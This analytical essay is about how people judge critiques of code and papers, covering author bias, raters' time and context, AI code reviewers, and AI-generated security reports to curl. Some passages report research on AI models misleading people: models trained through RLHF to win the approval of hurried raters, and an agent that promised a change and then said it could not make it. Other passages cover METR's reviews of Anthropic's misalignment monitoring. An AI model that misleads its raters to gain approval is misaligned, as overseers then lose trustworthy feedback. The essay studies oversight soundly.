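The programmers at Microsoft could usually open another file or ask a colleague, but an outsider judging an AI company's safety claims depends on what the company is willing to share.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that the company's AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its argument about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, relies partly on safeguards. These include systems that monitor how the models behave when Anthropic's own staff use them. The company published the report with some passages removed.

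METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, assessed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report using the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside rater judging the claim "Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it appears" might therefore reject it after reading the public version and accept it after reading the internal one.

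The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would miss this difference in reasons, which will matter more as the models become more capable.

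Even these reviewers had limited context. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, without the broader access that Anthropic has since announced for outside evaluators. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, the evaluators had extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the two reviews cover different parts of the report, we can't tell from comparing them what the additional data changed.

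Members of the public who read METR's reviews cannot see the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's judgment of them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such opaque judgments are a poor basis for safety standards. She thinks it is premature to talk about outside verification when companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute.

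A reviewer can at least disclose how much a verdict depends on hidden evidence. For the second review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. People who collect labels on critiques could do something similar by storing a list of what the rater saw with each label. Anyone who later finds two conflicting verdicts could check whether the raters disagreed or had read different things.

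### Too much to read, and knowledge that nobody wrote down

More context takes more time to read. The raters for Counsel spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service record and 30 minutes on each coding record, although they only had to judge steps that an AI had already flagged. More material may also make people less careful. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a code change rose. They suspect that reviewers skim large changes.

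Someone therefore has to select what the rater reads, and the selection can decide the verdict. A critic tends to choose passages that support the complaint, and an author tends to choose passages that answer it. Letting both add material gives the rater a better chance of seeing the decisive fact, but this still fails if neither knows which fact that is.

Teams can also write down more of what they know. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of respondents had seen or used the strategy of giving reviewers more information about what the author intended, and 26% put it among the two most helpful strategies. The figures for documenting unwritten knowledge about the code were 40% and 19%. These are opinions about what helped, and the researchers did not measure whether reviews improved. Documentation can also mislead, because people who have worked on a project know when to ignore its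 rules but rarely write that down. One interviewee complained that AI agents enforced recorded decisions more strictly than the team had intended.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) use blog posts and forum discussions to develop a theory that AI can make code review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. The theory summarises what practitioners believe and still needs testing.

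The traditional solution is to ask the author. The developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of reviews. But this works less well when an AI wrote the code. Newman and colleagues asked developers how often authors were unable to explain or justify a change, compared with before authors used AI. Of those who answered, 49% said this now happened more often and 26% said less often. One interviewee said an author had answered, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

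Documentation can't give a reason for writing the code that way if nobody ever had one. A rater who wants to know whether read-only access is a flaw must then find someone with the authority to decide what the program should do.

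## Choosing who judges: the author or an outsider

Whoever wrote the "/safedir" function could probably answer the read-only question in a sentence. Authors know what their work is for, what they tried first and which oddities are deliberate. But they also have a stake in the verdict, because admitting a flaw can mean losing a publication, doing an extra week of work or feeling embarrassed. Outside raters have no such reason to reject a critique, but they lack the author's knowledge and lose nothing if they get the verdict wrong.

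Having a stake in the work can make an author a fairer or a less fair judge of critiques. Researchers who have submitted a paper are harmed by every criticism the editors believe, but may never be harmed by a flaw that everybody misses. Programmers who will have to repair their software when it breaks have good reason to welcome a true warning. Authors are therefore likely to judge critiques more fairly when they will have to deal with the flaw themselves than when the critique decides whether their work is accepted. The direct measurements come from peer review, where authors mostly have reason to reject criticism.

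### Authors rating reviews of their own papers

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked volunteers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, to rate the reviews that submitted papers had received. The volunteers had four different roles:

| Role | Number | Reviews they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3,429 | All reviews of up to two of their own papers |
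| Reviewers | 2,395 | Other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed |
| External reviewers | 1,423 | All reviews of one paper in their area that they had not handled |
| Meta-reviewers, who each oversee several papers | 493 | Reviews of one paper they oversaw |

Together these 7,740 people made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. They scored each review overall on a 7-point scale and used 5-point scales to score whether the reviewer understood the paper, covered everything required, supported the criticisms and gave constructive advice.

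Authors gave higher scores to reviews that recommended accepting their papers, but this may be because people who recommend rejection write worse reviews. Goldberg and colleagues therefore compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, one favourable and one unfavourable, that the same author had rated. The longer review in each pair was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two people other than the authors had also rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were no more than a point apart. Across these 418 pairs, authors scored the unfavourable review 1.4 points lower on average.

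The researchers also calculated a rank statistic, τ (tau), which uses only the order of the scores. This avoids assuming that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 5 to 6. Here it is

τ = (pairs in which the favourable review scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

If the recommendation made no difference, τ would be about 0.5, but it was 0.82. For example, τ would be 0.82 if the favourable review won 74 of 100 pairs, tied 16 and lost 10.

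Bias seems the better explanation for most of the gap, though part of it could reflect what authors know about their own work. An author may recognise a misunderstanding that the other raters missed, and unfavourable reviews may contain more of them. But authors also rated unfavourable reviews almost a full point lower for coverage, which takes little inside knowledge to judge. Scores from the other three groups, which included people who had reviewed the same paper, showed no strong trend with the recommendation. The authors also had nothing to gain from biased ratings, because the ratings had no effect on whether the conference accepted their papers.

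Authors also differed more from one another in how harshly they rated. Goldberg and colleagues used a model to split each score into the quality of the review, the rater's general leniency and a remainder. Among authors, leniency varied 0.78 times as much as review quality, compared with about 0.45 times in the other groups. The same bias may explain some of this difference, since an author whose reviews are all unfavourable may mark all of them down.

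Authors can be wrong even about what their own paper contains. Researchers who run a clinical trial are supposed to register in advance which outcomes they will measure, so they cannot later report only the flattering ones. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked trials in five leading medical journals against these records and sent the journals 58 correction letters. The journals published 23 of them, and 20 teams of authors replied. Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. One team wrote that some missing results would appear in a later publication, "as stated in the headline paper", but the paper did not say so.

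Goldacre and colleagues were the critics in this dispute and also judged the replies, so they had a stake in the result. (Contractors have also given inflated ratings to critiques they wrote themselves.) Anyone can check whether a paper contains a particular statement, but some of the arguments were about the standard. One team objected to counting the same measurement at several points in time as several outcomes, and a reader can't settle that by looking at the registry.

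### What outsiders go by

The same NeurIPS study included a randomised trial that shows how outsiders can go wrong. Goldberg and colleagues took one review of each of ten papers and padded it with text that added nothing. They repeated the form's headings as introductory sentences, copied the summary into other sections and inserted the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly gave each of 458 external evaluators either the original or the padded version of one review.

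The average score rose from 3.73 for the originals to 4.29 for the padded versions. To calculate τ, the researchers compared every score for a padded review with every score for its original. The padded version scored higher in 64% of these comparisons, counting each tie as half (τ = 0.64). Coverage scores rose the most, by 0.83 points on the 5-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new.

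These evaluators were experienced reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the paper's area, and they had the paper in front of them. Contractors judging unfamiliar work would probably find it at least as hard to tell substance from padding, and an AI critic can easily add padding. We can't tell from the trial whether padding would have influenced authors less, because the researchers could not include authors or the original reviewers, who had already seen the real reviews.

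People also often disagreed about which reviews were better. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of evaluators who had rated the same two reviews. Excluding ties, the evaluators ranked the reviews in opposite orders in 28% to 32% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. Random scoring would produce 50% disagreement.

All these scores are for whole reviews, and nobody had to decide whether a particular claimed flaw existed. Older research on journals has the same limitation. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* used a standard questionnaire, the Review Quality Instrument. The paper acknowledges that the questionnaire measures how detailed and thorough a report is, but not whether its criticism is valid, because judging that requires specialist knowledge. An outsider's high score may therefore mean only that the review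 looks good. A narrow claim with a failing input leaves less room for padding or wounded pride to affect the judgment, but none of these studies tested that.

### Treating what authors do as their verdict

An organisation can watch how authors respond to a critique instead of asking for their opinion of it. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of an AI reviewer's comments. Changing code takes some effort, and the programmers have to work with the result, so a code change is in some ways better evidence than a friendly rating. It also takes almost no work to collect.

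*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used authors' written replies in a similar way. The researchers took about 19,000 papers submitted to the conference ICLR and had a language model label each criticism according to the authors' reply. A criticism counts as valid if the authors agree with it, and as successful if they also promise to revise the paper or take up the point in future work. The researchers then trained an AI critic on the successful criticisms.

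But ICLR authors write these replies to the people scoring their paper, so they may concede a point they think is wrong to please a reviewer, or dispute one they know is right to protect their score. Mun and colleagues had people check the model's labels, and about 94% were accurate. That check establishes whether the authors agreed with a criticism, not whether the criticism was true.

Whether authors comply also depends on how much work it takes. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* examined how authors of accepted manuscripts responded to reviewers. They made changes after 81.8% of comments other than praise. They always made changes when a comment concerned statistical reporting or readability, but did so only 37.2% of the time when a reviewer wanted alternative or additional analyses. Some of those requests may have been unreasonable, but running a new analysis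 also takes far longer than rewording a sentence. A label based on compliance doesn't distinguish between these two reasons for not making a change.

In code review, the results depend heavily on which action the researchers count. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments that three AI tools made on 341 open-source projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone had closed its discussion thread. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a much stricter test on another set of projects. It counted a suggested edit as adopted only if a developer changed the line to be more like the suggestion, nobody reversed the change and the project accepted the work. AI reviewers' suggestions passed this test 16.6% of the time, compared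 with 56.5% for human reviewers. The projects and tools differed, but the definitions probably account for much of the gap between 17% and 73%.

An unresolved comment is even harder to interpret. Of the 15,652 that Cynthia and colleagues found, 1,056 had received a reply, so nobody had given a reason for the other 93%. The researchers read 470 of the threads with replies. In 114, developers had accepted the comment but never closed the thread. In 112, they said the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 they said the AI was wrong. The rest included plans to deal with the matter later, requests for someone else to do it, and open disagreements.

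The most active contributors to each project said the code was deliberate in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for the others. The discussions alone don't show whether this is because they know the project well enough to recognise design decisions that an AI reviewer mistakes for errors, or because they are readier to defend a design they helped shape.

An author who rejects a critique may still agree with part of it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in another way. Labeling both groups "not adopted" hides the fact that the critic had found something worth fixing in the second. In another 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem but the researchers found no matching change. *Does AI Code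 Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) also looked at replies to AI comments that developers had not acted on. In 10% of the replies the developer seemed willing to follow the advice, and in 14% the comment had prompted some reflection.

When authors do change the code, the fault may still be there. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that applying an edit, closing a thread and repairing a fault are distinct outcomes. In Alenezi's example, a function should reject any quantity that is not positive, and a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The code then goes through four changes:

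1. A programmer reformats the line. The comment now refers to text that no longer exists, but the function still accepts −3.
2. The programmer adds a test that rejects negative numbers but still lets zero through.
3. The programmer moves the test into a separate helper function, which correctly rejects zero as well.
4. Someone edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again.

The fault is absent only after step 3. Someone who judged by changed lines would call it repaired after step 1, and someone who tried only the reviewer's example would call it repaired from step 2 onwards.

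Alenezi built artificial histories around 441 such complaints and tested a rule that counts a fault as fixed as soon as the criticised lines change. In 460 of the 631 cases where the fault was still present, the rule counted it as fixed. This rate depends on how many cosmetic edits and later relapses Alenezi put into the histories, so it isn't an estimate of how often the rule fails in real projects. But the events that make the rule fail are all ordinary in programming.

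The same action by an author can therefore have several explanations:

| What the author does | What it can mean apart from "the claim is right" or "the claim is wrong" |
|---|---|
| Makes the suggested change | The change was cheap, the author wanted to satisfy the reviewer, or an AI tool applied it without anyone checking the claim |
| Makes a different change | The flaw was real but the proposed remedy was bad, or the edit had nothing to do with the comment |
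| Closes the thread | The author fixed the problem, dismissed it or was tidying up |
| Promises to act later | The flaw is real but minor, or the author is refusing politely |
| Does nothing | The author disagreed, never read the comment, forgot to close the thread or abandoned the work |

The first of these doubts applies to OpenAI's 52.7%. Trębacz and colleagues mention that Codex, the company's coding agent, often helped the authors make the change. If an author passes the comment to Codex and accepts whatever comes back, the change is weak evidence that a person found the comment correct.

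### Getting a fairer answer from authors

One way to reduce authors' bias is to have them rate a critique before they learn how the reviewer judged their work. ALMA, a large telescope in Chile, has the teams that apply for observing time review one another's proposals. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) report that applicants rated 27% of the comments they received as inaccurate or unhelpful. These ratings correlated with the rank the reviewer had given the proposal, which applicants saw next to the comment. Carpenter and Corvillón think that seeing the rank probably contributed to the bias.

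In *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) propose releasing each review in two stages. Authors would first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions, and would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. They would see the weaknesses and the score only after this rating was final. Kim and colleagues expect this to prevent authors from retaliating for a bad score, but they have not tested it.

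They also consider the objection that reviewers would write long lists of strengths to win good ratings, and suggest a length limit. The padding trial gives some reason to take that objection seriously. A more basic problem for labeling critiques is that the authors never rate the weaknesses. The procedure measures whether the reviewer understood the paper, but a reviewer who understood it perfectly can still claim a flaw that does not exist.

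Hiding the score while showing the weaknesses would help only partly, because a list of faults makes the reviewer's opinion fairly obvious. It may work better to ask the author for the deciding fact before showing the critique. For example, someone could ask whoever wrote the "/safedir" function whether its users need to change the files, without mentioning that a critic has called read-only access a flaw. The author then has no reason to prefer one answer. This is practical only when somebody already knows which fact the verdict depends on.

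Another remedy is to require authors who reject a claim to give a reason that someone else can check. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for authors who accuse a reviewer of having used AI. In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues collected, one developer answered a warning about unsafe input with "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case", and an outsider can read those lines to decide whether the developer was right. Another developer told Copilot to go home because it was drunk. That dismissal may have been fair, but it gives an outsider no reason to check.

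An author's answer that "this is intentional" is often true, but it is also the easiest excuse for a mistake. A note or specification the author wrote before the dispute is much better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, which is why trial registries date every entry.

The critic can also supply something checkable, such as an input that makes the program fail. If the author says the flaw is gone, anyone can try the input again. But one example rarely covers the whole complaint. In Alenezi's histories, re-running the reviewer's example after every change still missed 37% of the remaining faults, partly because Alenezi had designed the incomplete repairs to pass it. Using three different checks reduced the share missed to 11%.

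If the author and the critic still disagree, a third person can decide, preferably one who knows the work but is not responsible for it. In its 2025 round, ALMA stopped relying on applicants to rate reviewers' comments and instead asked reviewers to rate the comments others had written on the same proposals. These reviewers had already read the proposals closely, and they saw neither the ranks nor the commenters' names. Carpenter and Corvillón collected 3,420 evaluations from 228 reviewers, who rated 54% of the comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low. Because ALMA also changed the rating categories, the results cannot show how much the applicants' bias had lowered the earlier scores.

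We also don't know how accurately these informed outsiders judged the comments. They gave similar ratings to comments from reviewers who knew the proposal's topic well and from those who said they knew little about it. Knowing the topic may make little difference to the quality of a comment, or the raters may have failed to notice the difference. They had also ranked the proposals themselves, and may have preferred comments that matched their own opinion.

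In a software company, a suitable third person might be someone from another team who has reviewed the same file before. At Microsoft, Bosu and colleagues found that knowing the file made reviewers' comments much more useful, while being on the author's team made almost no difference. Sending this person only disputes would limit the work but miss false claims that the author accepted to save time, so a few of the accepted claims need checking too.

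### When no person wrote the work

All of this assumes that somebody has an author's knowledge, which is less certain when an AI agent wrote the code. The person who requested a function still knows what it is for. That is enough to judge some claims, but not those that depend on why the agent chose one method over another.

This makes it harder to interpret authors' actions. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely. According to Trębacz and colleagues, 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on changes that people wrote. For the Codex changes, "author" has to mean whoever is in charge of the change. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code, but acknowledge that the two kinds of change may differ in other ways.

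The similar rates are reassuring only if the people in charge judge both kinds of comment equally well. Someone who did not write the code may dismiss a correct comment because they cannot see the problem. They may also accept a false one because they have no grounds for objecting and Codex can make the change in a minute. These errors push the rate in opposite directions, so it could stay near 50% while the verdicts became much less reliable. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code. If Codex makes the correction too, the human may do nothing more than not object.

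One could ask the agent that wrote the code, which can reply quickly and may still have its instructions. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* describes a 16-turn exchange in which a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate change. The agent promised to do so, but when the reviewer asked where the new change was, it replied that it could not create one. On average, discussions were 11.8% longer when people reviewed code written by AI than code written by other people. An agent can also give a plausible reason for a design choice even if that reason did not influence the code, so its explanation is useful mainly when someone can check it against the original instructions or by running the program.

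Some AI-written work may have nobody who cares about the verdict. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied code changes by AI agents in open-source projects. Projects accepted 45.2% of the 281 changes that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy AI comments contribute to this gap, although they note that correlation does not establish a cause. The gap could equally arise because people do not bother to review changes they never wanted. In that case, a project's decision to close a change would not show whether the AI's criticisms were correct.

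Tests cannot entirely replace the missing author either. Alenezi had an AI agent write tests for a complete repair, giving it only the review comment and the original code. The verdicts from these tests matched those from the study's own tests in 92.8% of cases. The disagreements were concentrated in three of the twelve kinds of problem, where the comment had not specified the intended behavior. One unanswered question was whether a function may alter a list that belongs to the code calling it. More testing would not have settled that, because somebody first has to decide what the function should do.

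People who commission work from an AI agent can write down some of these intentions before the agent starts, including who will use the result and what it must never do. An outside rater can then judge many claims against that record. For anything the record omits, somebody has to make the choice that a human author would have made while writing. Suppose a critic objects to read-only access, and the responsible manager decides that visitors should never be able to edit the files. The objection fails from then on, but because of a new decision rather than an intention that already existed. A label on that critique should record who decided and when, because a different manager could reasonably have decided the opposite.

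## Deciding how much time a verdict needs

A written record of what a program is for helps only a rater who has time to read it. The programmer who wrote the "/safedir" function last week can judge most comments on it within minutes, while an outsider first has to read the function and find out what its users do. The rater spends this learning time once per artifact, then spends checking time on testing each claimed flaw.

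### Learning the work and checking the claim

If learning an artifact takes L minutes and checking a claim takes c minutes, a rater who judges n claims about the artifact spends an average of L/n + c minutes per verdict. Suppose L = 40 and c = 10. A rater who judges ten claims spends 14 minutes per verdict, 10 of them checking the claim. A rater who judges only one claim spends 50 minutes, 40 of them learning the artifact. A company that gives each contractor one claim per program therefore pays mainly for the time contractors spend learning the program.

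The best measurement of this gap comes from repairing code rather than judging claims about it. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of an internal code base on the same five issues. Both groups had to write the repair, so much of the difference probably comes from working out how the code behaves, although the maintainers may also have been better programmers. Even on METR's other tasks, which were designed to need little context, people in 50 recorded attempts spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

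Bad code probably takes longer to learn. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) reports that developers who had written little of a file resolved issues more slowly when the code was low quality.

Raters also have to learn the job itself, which can take months, but the same training can serve them for thousands of verdicts. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new annotators needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on test items. Describing one aspect of a video then took two to five minutes. Training was the project's largest single cost. A trained rater who moves on to an unfamiliar program keeps these skills but still has to learn the program.

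Giving one rater all the claims about an artifact takes the least rater time, but a rater who misunderstands the artifact may get all of them wrong in the same way. A second rater can catch this only by also taking the time to learn the artifact.

### When a claim is worth checking

The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use for OpenAI's code reviewer puts a price on the difference between authors and outsiders. In shorter notation, it values a claimed flaw at

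p × S − C − (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the claim is correct, S the cost saved, C the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a claim has a 70% chance of being correct, that a real flaw caught now saves 60 minutes of later work, and that a false alarm wastes another 20. The value is then 42 − C − 6, or 36 − C. An author who checks the claim in 10 minutes gains 26 minutes. An outsider who needs 50 minutes loses 14.

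Setting the value to zero gives the break-even checking time:

C = p × S − (1 − p) × F

Here it is 36 minutes. The outsider can get below that by judging more claims about the same program:

| Claims judged | Minutes per verdict | Gain or loss per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −14 |
| 2 | 30 | +6 |
| 5 | 18 | +18 |
| 10 | 14 | +22 |

Raising the critic's precision, p, from 70% to 80% adds only 8 minutes to the break-even time, while already knowing the program saves an outsider 40 minutes. A single claim is worth the 50 minutes an outsider new to the program needs only if the critic is right at least 87.5% of the time, but 37.5% is enough for the author.

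Even a correct claim may not be worth the time it takes to read. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. They accepted somewhat lower recall to avoid bothering people with such findings and with false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They also found that giving the AI reviewer more computing time mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. A company can therefore use more computing time to raise p before anyone reads the claim.

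The formula assumes that the check gives the right answer, but an outsider can spend 50 minutes and still be wrong. It also counts only what the finding is worth to the project. If a developer uses the verdict to train a critic, that one verdict can also influence many later critiques. The developer might then sensibly pay for 50 minutes of an outsider's time, if the verdict is likely to be correct.

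### Reports that arrive after the author has moved on

Authors lose part of their advantage once they turn to other work. Facebook found this out when it introduced Infer, which looks for bugs in code without running it. At first, Infer examined the whole Android app every night and listed the issues it found. Its team assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers acted on almost none of the reports, even though the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms.

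The team then had Infer comment on each code change while colleagues reviewed it, and developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues. Peter O'Hearn, who worked on Infer, dates this "stark lesson" to 2014 in his slides for *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* and stresses that the analysis was the same both times.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. First, someone busy with one problem has to set it aside and recall another before judging a report about older code, and so spends part of the learning time twice. During review, the relevant code is already fresh. Second, the nightly list often reached the wrong person, since whoever caused a bug might have left the company. Infer took about 15 minutes per change, and the team thought a tool that took an hour might comment too late to be useful.

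But this was not a controlled experiment. During review, Infer reported only bugs that the change had introduced, while the nightly list included old ones that had perhaps been in the app for years without serious harm. Code is also easier to fix before it is merged into the main version, and colleagues are watching during review. And the fix rates don't measure how many reports were correct.

The developers may not have looked at the nightly reports. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), reports about code already in the main version usually go to an engineer's task list, which can easily hold hundreds of items. An engineer might spend hours on a report that turns out to be noise. An organisation that treats authors' actions as verdicts should therefore record when each report arrived, because ignoring a report during review means something different from ignoring it on a long list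 six months later.

### Raters with three minutes

Outside raters usually work to a limit that someone else has set. An influential experiment from 2024 shows how badly a tight limit can turn out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models to win human approval and tested whether people could still tell when the models were wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model to score highly with a reward model.)

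In one task, a model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and the 35 raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Even before the approval training, the raters were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Groups of three to five people had been able to establish the correct answers without a time limit.

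After the training, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They approved 30% of the wrong programs written before the training and 48% of those written after it. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they were not taking less care.

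The programming task suggests that training a model on a hurried rater's approval rewards faulty work that passes the few checks the rater has time to make. In a trial, students had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated human approval by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that raters wrote for them. They were also harder to read, which made raters depend on tests even more.

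*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how the models came to mislead people. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. Training could therefore hardly teach a model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound correct. When the researchers corrected these faults and used a newer model in one of the three setups, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate.

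In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend withholding the passages from the reward model by arguing that people with limited time cannot check long texts. This fairly describes many raters, but those in the experiment could at least search the passage for three minutes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters, so its measurements of what hurried raters will approve still stand.

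The raters judged answers, not critiques, and everyone doing the same task had the same time limit, so we cannot tell from the results how much a longer limit would have helped. The pay may have mattered too. For each program, raters earned $9 if they were fully certain and right, $1 if they were fully certain and wrong, and $2 if they said they were unsure. A rater who was only guessing could therefore average $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn readers not to treat the confidence scores as true probabilities. A company that wants honest labels should instead let raters return a claim as unresolved when their time runs out, without losing money.

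### What raters do with more time

More recent studies give little reason to think a longer limit would be enough by itself. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-written suggestions in an annotation task. Those who spent longer overall were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also "corrected" more entries that had been right. The paper suggests that long scrutiny may lead people to see errors that aren't there, or that unsure people both take longer and flag more. A rater judging a critique could likewise confirm a false alarm after staring at the code until something looked wrong. But the participants chose their own pace, so careful people may simply have worked more slowly.

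What the rater checks probably matters more than how long the rater spends. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing an AI agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught the defect much more often on some tasks than on others. With another hour, they might just have run more of the same tests.

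Faster checking can hide the same problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors sooner and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that measured only time per verdict would have counted the display as a success.

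Expectations also affect which checks a reviewer makes. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 30% of the drafts under review contained an error. When the reviewer was told the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup of the source data. When the stated rate was 3%, 29 of 40 included none, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Looking up a line that exposed the wrong figure always led the reviewer to correct it.

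Skipping these checks saved 21 minutes per draft, but each error that got through lost 600 minutes, so the average loss was 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes. The experiment's prompt set the 600-minute figure, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't measure real working time. Raters who hear that an AI critic is usually right may likewise stop making the check that would expose its remaining false alarms. Their verdicts would then make the critic look even more precise than it is.

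The time limit for a verdict should depend on how long it takes to do the check that would settle the claim. Running a supplied input may take two minutes, while establishing that no other part of a program prevents a crash could take an afternoon. Someone who knows the work can estimate the time needed, and the rater can record whether they completed the check.

### Security reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, regularly judge critiques from strangers. Researchers report supposed security flaws, and a small team decides whether each is real and how serious it is. Some of the maintainers have known the code for decades, so they spend most of their time checking the reports rather than learning the code. Founder Daniel Stenberg has published figures throughout the recent surge in AI-written reports.

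In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of it.

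AI also produced valuable reports that year. In October, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that the team had worked through 809 potential issues reported by AI tools from two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 120 of them, or 15%, were real problems, which the team fixed. In one week that December, Stenberg spent "many" hours on possible security issues. Two of the six new reports were slop and one was real. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

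The project stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1, 2026, and from March their quality rose sharply. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, that the volume of reports was about double that of 2025, and that almost every report now involved AI. Maintainers of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, described the same trend when he asked them informally. By mid-April, Stenberg was counting one report every 20 hours.

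Better reports did not mean less work, because a true report needs a repair and a public explanation as well as the verdict that a false one needs. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes verifying the claim, assessing its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug first appeared, writing a detailed advisory, and keeping the researcher and the team informed. This work took up almost all his days in May. He already typically worked 50 hours a week on curl, and he was now working more than ever. His posts do not separate the hours spent on verdicts from the hours spent on repairs, so they do not show whether verdicts had become quicker.

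Much of the remaining difficulty lies in judging harm. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches free software for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, but 91% if any bug counts. The team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the 45 findings earlier in the year. Each finding came with a way to reproduce it, which makes the reported behavior quicker to confirm. But AI tools often find strange combinations of options that no real user is likely to try, and a person still has to decide whether anyone could be harmed.

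The completely wrong claim had the situation backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. A rater with ten minutes and no knowledge of curl might well have approved the claim.

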